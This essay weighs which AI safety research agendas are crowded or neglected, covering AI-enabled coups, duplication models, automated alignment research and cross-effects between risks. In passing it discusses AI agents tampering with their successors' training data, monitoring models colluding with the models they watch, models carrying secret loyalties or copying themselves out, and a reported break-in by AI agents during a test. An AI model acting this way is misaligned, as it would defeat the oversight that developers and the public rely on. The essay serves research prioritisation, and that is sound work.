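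Some of the work is already fairly well defined. Davidson and colleagues want companies to check models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help insert any. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and bar any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They believe such measures could make the risk very low if work begins now, though they admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. An audit for secret loyalties is hard to misuse, so it carries less risk of backfiring than a detailed study of how to stage a coup.

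Newcomers to gradual disempowerment have less to build on. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and Todd has found no convincing proposal either. 80,000 Hours lists it among its emerging priorities, along with catastrophic AI misuse, and wants more people to clarify the problem and perhaps work out what to do about it. Todd thinks the right person could do more good by pioneering work on a problem like this than by working on the ones he ranks highest.

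Low tractability therefore seems a stronger argument against working on gradual disempowerment than against working to prevent power grabs. Still, the first people who try to prevent power grabs may struggle. In a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, an employee of the funder Coefficient Giving hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50 people".

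### Should the same harm count twice?

Research automation can concentrate power, for example if one company automates its research first and leaves its rivals behind. But power can also become concentrated without a runaway speed-up in research. If AI became good and cheap enough to replace workers and soldiers, it would weaken everyone whose influence depends on others needing their labour.

Power concentration that comes through research automation belongs under both headings, provided the people working on it are also counted under both. Forethought's eight staff are already in the narrow count of 100 for research automation, and some of them work on AI-enabled coups. If all eight are also among the 40 specialists in power concentration, the two fields have 132 people in total, because adding 100 and 40 would count those eight twice. Anyone who treats a takeover by a company as a harm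 of research automation should also count any of the other 32 specialists who work on preventing one. Even if all 32 do, the count for research automation rises only to 132, and it still looks neglected. A specialist who works only on how armies buy robots belongs under power concentration alone.

DeepMind's risk categories leave out a coup by the people who run an AI developer. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that nobody intends, which excludes any deliberate coup, and misuse as use of an AI system against its developer's intent, which excludes a coup by the developer's own leaders. A company that divided its safety staff along these lines could have one team for hackers and another for misaligned models, but nobody responsible for preventing a coup by its own chief executive.

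## Does crowding a small field onto one agenda lower the value of further work?

The headcounts for research automation combine people who do very different jobs. Engineers test whether a model can do AI research, security specialists keep the model's weights from leaking, and lawyers draft limits on its use. Their work hardly overlaps, so one of these agendas can be crowded while the others are short of people.

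Tests of AI research ability are the agenda most likely to be crowded. METR, which is best known for such tests, employs nearly half of the people in the narrow count who work at named organisations, and companies and government institutes also run their own tests. Researchers call a test "saturated" when models approach a perfect score on it, and someone then has to build a harder one because the test no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. This kind of saturation creates work, so it is not evidence that the agenda is saturated in the sense of having too little work left.

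In a 2025 call for projects, Open Philanthropy wrote that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". It offered grants typically ranging from $200,000 to $5 million, which suggests it saw room for more work. Some kinds of evaluation need more work than others, though. A tenth test of whether agents can fix bugs would add little. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants benchmarks for tasks with no single checkable answer, such as giving research advice, where a first good test could add a lot.

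### The cost of duplication

Economists who study growth call duplicated research "stepping on toes". If two laboratories race to the same discovery, the slower one may add nothing. A common way to model this is to suppose that when L researchers work at the same time,

output = L^λ

where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, nobody duplicates anything and twice as many researchers produce twice as much. When λ is 0.5, doubling 200 researchers to 400 raises output by only 41 percent, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The marginal researcher adds λ × L^(λ−1), the slope of the curve, which falls to 71 percent of what it was before.

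| λ | Rise in output when 200 researchers become 400 | What the marginal researcher adds, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 59% |

Models of automated AI research use the same exponent, λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to a company's researchers and computing power combined and calls it a possible "parallelization penalty". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises research effort to the power λ.

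The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the history of economic growth can't supply a better one by itself. In the version that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses,

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. For growth to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of S must equal β times the growth rate of A. Steady growth therefore reveals only the ratio of β to λ. The economists who wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimated β at 3.1 by assuming that λ was 1. A λ of 0.5 would fit the same growth rates with a β of about 1.55.

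The two exponents represent different problems, and someone deciding whether to leave an agenda should find out which problem it has. If three teams published the same result, they could have avoided the waste by sharing their plans. Better coordination won't reverse the decline if every team's results get smaller each year because the easy ones are gone.

Duplication by itself is a weak reason to avoid a popular agenda in a small field. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so the field would have to grow from 200 people to 20,000 before the next person added a tenth as much as before. Duplication is a better reason to open a second agenda. Four hundred researchers on one agenda produce √400 = 20 units, while 200 on each of two produce 2 × √200, or about 28. Even if a unit of output from the second agenda is worth half as much, total value is highest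 with 80 of the 400 people working on it.

### When some people should back the weaker approach

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered scientists choosing between two methods for solving a problem, one of which looks more promising. If every scientist picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other. But the community needs only one method to work, so it may do better if some members try the less promising one.

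Suppose a hundred researchers want to catch AI agents that tamper with the training data of their successors. They could build a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, or they could look for traces of tampering in the data itself. With n people working on it, the first approach has a 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)) chance of success, and the second has a 0.3(1 − e^(−n/20)) chance. However many people join, these chances can't exceed 60 percent and 30 percent. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their individual chances.

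| People on the first and second approach | First works | Second works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 90 and 10 | 59% | 12% | 64% |
| 80 and 20 | 59% | 19% | 67% |
| 60 and 40 | 57% | 26% | 68% |
| 50 and 50 | 55% | 28% | 67% |

The first approach is saturated well before it has a hundred people. The hundredth person adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, but would add about 0.6 points, nearly 30 times as much, by switching to the empty approach. The exact split matters much less, since any split from 50/50 to 80/20 comes within two percentage points of the best result.

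This depends on the approaches being independent. If looking for traces in the data could succeed only where reading the agents' reasoning would also have succeeded, the 60 and 40 split would give a 57 percent chance, which is worse than putting everyone on the first approach. Two teams that train different monitors on the same examples of bad behaviour may be close to that situation. If the field has fewer than about 25 researchers, all of them should work on the first approach, because each one still adds so much to its chance of success.

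The case for spreading out gets stronger when people can't tell which approach is better. If they all worked on the same one, picked at random, the chance of success would average 45 percent. An even split between the two would still give a 67 percent chance.

Safety researchers find it hard to tell which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences people were highly confident in. These were single proposals written by an AI model, and whole agendas may be easier to compare. Still, the result is a reason not to move everyone off an agenda just because most people think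 it looks weaker.

Kitcher thought that ambition could achieve what a planner would. If the people on a successful approach share the credit equally, someone on the crowded approach can expect only a small share, so some will move to the weaker approach, where fewer people would share it. In the invented case, they would stop moving with about 72 people on the first approach and 28 on the second. The chance of success would then be almost 68 percent, so a hundred people who care only about credit would get nearly all of the available benefit.

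Michael Strevens replied in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science instead gives nearly all of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, even if a rival was a week behind. He argued that this rule suits problems where a second success adds little benefit to society, because it steers scientists towards an efficient division of labour.

In AI safety, ambition is less reliable at leading researchers to neglected work. They get no recognition for a catastrophe that didn't happen, and it may take years to learn whether an approach worked. Meanwhile they need jobs, and employers tend to hire for the agendas they already have, so researchers who seek credit are drawn to agendas that are already crowded.

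### How concentrated was safety research?

The safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI was highly concentrated before the field turned to research automation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 approaches. Four approaches accounted for 69 of the papers: 31 on better ways to train models with human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on making models robust to unusual inputs, and 9 on safety evaluations. The other seven approaches shared 11 papers, with none on control or on multi-agent safety, which deals with what goes wrong when AI systems interact.

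Paper counts are a rough measure of effort. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and looked for keywords in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They acknowledge that this missed relevant work, including DeepMind's tests of how groups of AI agents cooperate. In a forum post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, commenting on the post, found that the data left out about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. Adding them would make the research look more concentrated, since interpretability already ranked second.

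Companies also had commercial reasons to crowd onto the leading approach, training with human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues warned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may pay to duplicate the companies' work. They expected companies to keep neglecting three approaches: multi-agent safety, designing systems that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", models that researchers build to misbehave so that they can study them. Each company has less reason to prevent multi-agent failures, for example, because it is hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems fail together.

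They were more hopeful about control, which they expected companies to take up if outsiders showed that it was promising. Much of that has since happened, and by 2026 OpenAI was running the monitoring system that METR helped test. An agenda that was empty in 2024 can be busy two years later, so a gap in old data is a poor reason to choose an agenda today. But the people who started work on control before the companies did probably did more good than their paper count suggests, because they also showed the companies that control was promising.

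Interpretability was still among the largest categories in McAleese's 2025 list of the field. Multi-agent safety has become more relevant to research automation because companies now run large teams of agents and use some models to monitor others. Delaney and colleagues point out that this oversight fails if the monitoring model colludes with the model it monitors. A researcher who wants to work on research automation in a less crowded area could start with multi-agent safety.

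Crowding can also slow a field by giving its members too much to read. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Chu and Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published more papers each year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers seldom joined the most cited. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded researchers fall back on well-known work. AI safety is far smaller than the subjects where this effect was strongest, so the study is better evidence of what could happen if the field grows than of what is happening now.

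### Too few people to learn from

A newcomer can add little to an agenda if nobody has time to supervise them, even if it has plenty of open questions. MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding safety organisations back. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so even organisations with money to spend mostly hire people who can work on their own.

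According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, each round of the MATS fellowship places about 120 people with about 100 mentors. About 600 applicants for experimental research reached the third stage of selection for the summer 2026 round, at least five for every place.

A shortage of mentors can make a field feel full when many questions remain. Suppose 40 senior researchers can each supervise three people. The 121st junior has to wait or take somebody else's place, regardless of which agenda they prefer. One more senior researcher makes room for three more juniors, and if that senior researcher starts a new agenda, the three can work on something nobody else is doing.

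MATS Research's interviews suggest that hiring reinforces the crowding, since employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. Yet MATS Research thinks that training people who can set new agendas may help the field more than adding researchers to existing ones. It depends on donations to train both kinds of researcher. Its conclusions are also impressions from interviews, so they don't show how much more an agenda-setter helps. But they fit the invented case, in which the first person to work on an approach did far more good than the hundredth person on a crowded one.

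### What a crowd is good for

Spreading out has drawbacks, and they are worst for a small field. Suppose the second approach in the invented case needs 15 people to build software and collect data before anyone else can make progress. One person who leaves the crowd achieves nothing. If 16 leave together, the overall chance of success rises very slightly, and if 40 leave, it rises to 66 percent. The field would still do better to divide, but no individual has a reason to go first. Advising individuals to pick the least crowded agenda would not solve this, but a funder could solve it by hiring a whole team at once.

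People on the same agenda can also learn from one another, which the formula L^λ leaves out when λ is below 1. An experiment with AI agents suggests that agents working in parallel achieve more when they can read one another's results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents tried to make a small model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. They shared a survey of earlier research and a forum for their results. They closed about 23 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one with the forum, and about 17 percent without it. Removing the survey cut the figure from 29 percent to 21. Each condition ran only once, so chance could explain some of these differences, and people may gain more or less than agents do.

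Duplicate work has some value when a mistake would be dangerous. Suppose a monitor has an even chance of working, and any study of it reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time. After one favourable study, the chance that it works is 80 percent. After a second, independent favourable study, it is 94 percent. Under the growth model, the second study is wasted effort, but it should be valuable to a company about to let thousands of agents train its next model. A tenth study would hardly change anyone's mind.

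These benefits are largest when an agenda has few people. An agenda with five people may need a sixth to maintain the shared software or check the results, while one with 300 probably already has people doing both. Critical mass is therefore a good reason to add people to a small agenda, but not to the largest one.

### How automated researchers change the sum

AI agents can now crowd a research agenda within days if its problems are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and answering harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on several safety tests. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. The best methods also worked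 on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The people were at a disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But much of the agents' usefulness comes from being able to make that many attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it trained models on, while the people earned $150.

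Suppose 200 people work on problems like these, and agents add the equivalent of 1,800 more. In the duplication model with λ at 0.5, the next person would add 32 percent of what they would have added without the agents. If another agenda was equally valuable before and the agents don't help with it, a newcomer would now do about three times as much good there.

That calculation treats people and agents as interchangeable. Chen and colleagues instead recommend a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine what the agents find. Someone who turns a vague worry into a good test may then do more good than before, because hundreds of agents can start work on it the next day. Someone who mainly suggests another training method probably does less, as agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in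 30 where they chose their own direction.

Agents also crowd onto the same methods. In the sycophancy runs, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used the same broad family of training methods. This did little visible harm, since scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose only unusual methods, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations that tested for power seeking, but worse in those that tested for sycophancy. A quick and reliable score can let researchers find out within hours that a popular method has stopped working, but most safety research has no such score.

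Researchers who use AI seem to converge too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that scientists doing research with AI publish about three times as many papers as others. But the range of topics scientists study shrinks by 4.6 percent as AI spreads, because the work moves to areas with a lot of data. Agents could also cause the overload that Chu and Evans found in large fields. The agents in Chen's experiment wrote 1,601 short papers, one for each method, 20 times as many as Delaney and colleagues found from three companies over two and a half years.

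More agents don't necessarily bring proportionally more progress, either. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel and sharing their papers reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone. But they sometimes ran similar experiments before seeing one another's results, and together they cost $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. The waste is minor at those prices, but it will matter more when each experiment needs weeks on thousands of chips.

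Harder questions leave more for people to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. Adding a thousand similar agents would not help much if they all missed the same errors, but a person who checked the work by a different method could help a great deal, even on an agenda that looks crowded.

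Choosing what to work on also remains difficult for models. Baig and colleagues built a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time and was the only one that Baig and colleagues found to score clearly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

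The comparison with people is also imperfect. Commenters on *TASTE* objected that the human researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. One estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had thought briefly and had no web access. One of the test's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed their answers.

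A larger study suggests that models fall short mainly on the details. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated those that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests the models weren't finding good ideas that scientists had missed. For now, a field can't rely on agents to choose a neglected agenda.

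Jan Wehner forecasts that AI will make most kinds of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. He scored five areas of each on seven factors, including how quickly researchers find out whether an idea worked and how much of the work is engineering. Capabilities research scored better on both of these. The exception was improving pretraining algorithms, because a shortage of computing power would hold agents back. Among the safety areas, he expects control and tests of dangerous capabilities to speed up sooner, and alignment theory last.

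Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and chose the weights himself, so the order is uncertain. A commenter objected that capabilities research also depends on rare insights, like the one behind the transformer, the design that most language models use. The forecast leaves out λ, which measures how well each kind of research divides among many workers. If a thousand agents can divide up model testing but not alignment theory, the gap between the two could be wider than he expects.

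If the order is roughly right, newcomers risk spending three years learning to do what agents will soon do for $4 an hour. The employers MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools, because juniors often accept bad code without noticing. Automation could therefore worsen the shortage of mentors, because it makes judgement more valuable while removing some of the junior jobs in which people acquire it.

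Waiting for agents to do the safety research is also risky, because capabilities may have advanced further by the time they can. Wehner suggests that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait could serve the same purpose if its staff use the time that way. Fourteen days is more than 50 times as long as Chen's agents needed, on average, to overtake the best human idea. That could be enough time to try thousands of methods on a problem with a good test, but if the problem still lacks one, most of the two weeks might go to deciding what to measure.

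## Can the risks be ranked separately when work on one changes another?

The comparisons so far include only the good people do on the problem they chose. But someone who slows down automated AI research may also give biologists more time to prepare for new pathogens, and someone who makes AI systems more obedient may also help a terrorist who gets hold of one. Effects like these can change how the problems rank.

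To include them, let xᵢ be the effort on risk i and Hⱼ the harm expected from risk j. Then

full return to effort on risk i = −(∂H₁/∂xᵢ + ∂H₂/∂xᵢ + ∂H₃/∂xᵢ + …)

Each term is the change in one harm when a little more effort goes to risk i, and the minus sign turns a fall in harm into a benefit. A separate ranking keeps only the term for risk i itself. The terms it drops are the cross-effects. Here is an example with invented numbers:

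| One more person works on | Harm prevented from research automation | Harm prevented from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing automated AI research | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Making models follow instructions better | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Filtering out dangerous requests | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If each person gets credit only for their effect on their own problem, filtering ranks first with 6 units and slowing research ranks last with 4. If their effect on the other problem also counts, slowing research ranks first and better instruction-following ranks last, although both are work on research automation. A single value for work on research automation would hide that difference.

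Each harm must appear in only one column for the totals to make sense. A biological attack by a person counts here as misuse, even if automated research produced the AI that helped the attacker.

### The upstream argument

The main case for a large, beneficial cross-effect draws on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They expect that runaway research would bring new weapons and power grabs sooner. If they are right, work on the risks of research automation should also reduce later misuse, though this last step is a reconstruction from their premises.

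Governments would have to rush their decisions, as in the paper's sped-up version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the American government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

Research would also speed up more in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, than in fields where experiments take time, such as drug development. This could be bad for biosecurity, because designing a pathogen may speed up more than testing a vaccine.

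Cryptography may be an early case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in the field. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A mathematical result can appear overnight, but banks and hospitals need much longer to replace their encryption.

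Faster research doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't argue that a fast decade would be worse than a slow century. For example, a single team might need two years to build a defence against each of ten dangerous abilities. If a new ability arrives every five years, the team finishes each defence before the next ability arrives. Each ability goes undefended for two years, for a total of 20 years of exposure.

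Now suppose research runs ten times as fast, so that a new ability arrives every six months, and AI helps the team work twice as fast. Each defence takes a year, so the team falls further behind with each new ability. The last ability goes undefended for five and a half years, and total exposure rises to 32.5 years. If a second team joins, work on each defence can start as soon as the ability arrives, and total exposure falls to 10 years, half the total at the slow pace.

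In this example, the harm comes from the queue, which either slower research or more defenders could remove. A second team would prevent 22.5 years of exposure at the fast pace of research but none at the slow pace. Someone who expects research to accelerate out of control therefore has reason both to slow it and to hire people to work on misuse. Anthropic makes the related point that securing and monitoring its own models will matter much more if they can build their successors.

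### Which work carries over?

The upstream argument is strongest for measures that slow research everywhere. If a law delayed dangerous abilities at every leading developer by two months, 500 people working on defences against misuse would gain 83 person-years, the equivalent of 42 more people working for two years. If only one company waited, an attacker could use a rival's model, and the defenders would gain much less.

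Monitoring a company's own AI agents helps less against misuse. A monitor that catches an agent tampering with its successor might also catch an employee who uses agents for a crime, but it can't stop an outsider with a downloaded model. Biosecurity officials could learn from measurements of how fast research is accelerating that new dangers will arrive sooner, but this prevents misuse only if they act on the warning.

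Filters on general-purpose models do little to reduce the risks of research automation, because refusing questions about pathogens doesn't slow AI research. Some work on misuse could even make research automation riskier. When a company holds back a model until its filters are ready, as Anthropic did in November 2026, its own staff may still be able to use the model for research. The company's lead then grows, and outsiders have less chance to notice problems with the model.

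### Could better alignment help attackers?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment research may increase the risk of misuse. They consider future AI systems that outperform people at essentially all intellectual work. Such a system might take power from humanity if it had goals of its own. But a would-be dictator needs a system that reliably does what its users or designers want, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a tool that keeps pursuing something else. They suspect that a milder version of this tradeoff exists with today's models.

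Companies commonly use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make its answers more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals altogether. A model's designers can also use the same techniques to give a safe model new goals, perhaps because a government forces them to. Even corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system's goals, would let whoever controls the system put it to a new use.

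Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone's interests would refuse to help one group subjugate another, and a very capable agent determined to resist misuse would usually succeed. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system could be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans for years. Another could be obedient enough to carry out one terrible attack but still liable to turn on its users. They examined only a few techniques and acknowledge that their conclusion is speculative.

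The effect of one more alignment researcher on misuse depends on what that person works on. Companies already pay for models that follow instructions, so one more person working on that would help attackers little. A researcher who looks for hidden goals in models would help them even less. Research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when users try to trick it, should reduce misuse. The loss of 3 units in the table is therefore too pessimistic for most alignment work, though it could be realistic for a published technique that lets any group train a powerful model to obey that group.

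### Work that serves several risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for social measures that reduce the risk of either misuse or AI takeover without raising the other. Their candidates include easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, making companies liable for harm, and checking who their customers are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a good reason to favour governance over narrow technical fixes in the fact that such measures seldom trade one risk for the other.

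They identify exceptions, such as when a company publishes a model's weights. Independent researchers can then study the model's safety and power is less concentrated, but attackers can remove the model's safeguards.

Protecting the weights of unpublished models is technical work that also reduces several risks. Thieves who copy a model's weights can do anything with it that its designers can, including training it to help with attacks. The incentive to steal is strong, since training a leading model already cost about $100 million when Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote. They note that even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. Theft would also give a rival a ready-made automated researcher and intensify the race. Some of the same protections would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers.

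A security engineer can be the best person to hire without ranking first on either danger, because the same work reduces both. In the invented example, an engineer who prevented 4 units of harm from each would come first overall with 8. But security does not prevent misuse of models whose weights are already public, or misuse by a company's own leaders. It may also help the leading company stay ahead, which is a drawback for anyone worried about concentrated power.

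### Which danger comes first?

Work finished after a catastrophe can't prevent it, so the ranking also depends on the order in which the dangers arrive. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 piece by the philosopher Toby Ord, weighs the reasons for acting early or late. The main reason to wait is that people understand distant dangers poorly, so they may spend years on the wrong danger or the wrong solution.

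Other work is worth more if it happens early. Changing a field's direction, learning skills and recruiting people all bring benefits for longer if they start sooner. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord thought that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work that grew the field or corrected its course might be worth ten times as much.

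Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. But by 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so people could study this directly, and nearsightedness about future risks was a weaker reason to wait. Spending a decade training someone had become riskier. Work with many stages, such as building vaccine factories or securing a company's computers, had become urgent, even for dangers that might still be several years away.

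Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things equal, people should favour dangers that may come early. A danger that comes late will have had more people working on it by then, so with diminishing returns one more person adds less. His model compares two dangers, A and B:

value of work on A ÷ value of work on B = (p_A ÷ p_B) × (n_A ÷ n_B) × (r_B ÷ r_A)

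Here p is the chance of having to face the danger, n is how well today's work will apply to it, and r is the total effort devoted to it before it arrives, weighted by relevance. The formula assumes logarithmic returns.

Cotton-Barratt applied it to AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The median estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute gave a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 in favour of preparing for early AI. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work in future, preparing for late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI. The estimates varied so much that one person's guesses could reverse another's conclusion.

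The most useful part of the formula here is r, which replaces today's headcount with all the work done before a deadline. Suppose 500 people work on catastrophic misuse, their number stays constant, and the danger arrives in two years. They will have done 1,000 person-years of work by then. Now suppose 100 people work on the risk from research automation today, their number doubles every year, and the danger is four years away. They will have done 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 person-years.

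If the two dangers are otherwise equal, research automation is the better choice by 5 to 1 on today's headcounts, but misuse is the better choice by 1.5 to 1 on the totals. If the two deadlines were swapped, research automation would lead on the totals by almost 7 to 1. Earlier work would change these totals, but the example shows that someone who knows every headcount can still choose wrongly without some idea of the deadlines.

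Misuse might well come first, since a single group with one capable model could attempt an attack, while runaway research also requires a lot of computing power. But acting too late may do more harm with research automation. Society can learn from a small attack and prepare for the next one, but it might never recover from a takeover by a misaligned AI or by the company that built it. The deadlines also depend on each other, because faster AI research could bring misuse forward. Cotton-Barratt's second model treats work on the two problems as independent. He calls this unrealistic and wasn't sure in which direction it skews the results. Because it is uncertain when AI will transform the world, Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines* that people think about their work collectively, as a portfolio.

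### What if research never runs away?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of the upstream argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that a better model changes little until companies build products with it and organisations learn to use them. For almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit.

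Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's role in AI research will probably grow gradually rather than accelerate out of control. In any case, they believe most of the danger comes from how people deploy AI, so faster laboratory progress matters less. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against phishing, for example, they recommend better email filters and browser protections, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Against biological weapons, they recommend controls on the purchase of dangerous materials.

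They expect the same defences to work against misaligned AI. If so, the most important cross-effect is that of misuse work on research automation, and the usual upstream argument is backwards. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate the market and create single points of failure. But they concede that open models, which they favour for resilience, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

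The slow spread of technology is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers. But defenders often do have to wait. A hospital, for example, must buy, test and install new protections. *Altman's warning on AI bugs marks a cyber defense threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's chief executive told Stanford students that defenders could no longer simply patch every bug. One executive's remark doesn't settle the matter, but it is a reason to work on getting repairs installed as well as on finding bugs.

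The events of 2026 also weakened the essay's account of misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system that takes commands too literally would fail in harmless settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the damage happened during a test. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents its response to such cases as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community.

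It is harder to judge whether research will run away. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software task the best models can complete half the time has been doubling every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. It also notes that forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

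Rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a runaway loop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that he now expects AI research to be automated end to end. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this will cause a sudden take-off. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. This fits either view, because a doubling could be a one-off gain or the start of runaway improvement.

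Williams sympathises with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive. He thinks the arguments show, at most, that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about its speed and scale, not about the direction AI is heading.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites how quickly models were catching up with the best human forecasters, and an experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in online debates when it had personal information about them. But matching the best forecasters would not refute the first prediction, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.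 The reply also accepts that resilience may be the right policy even if AI is not normal technology.

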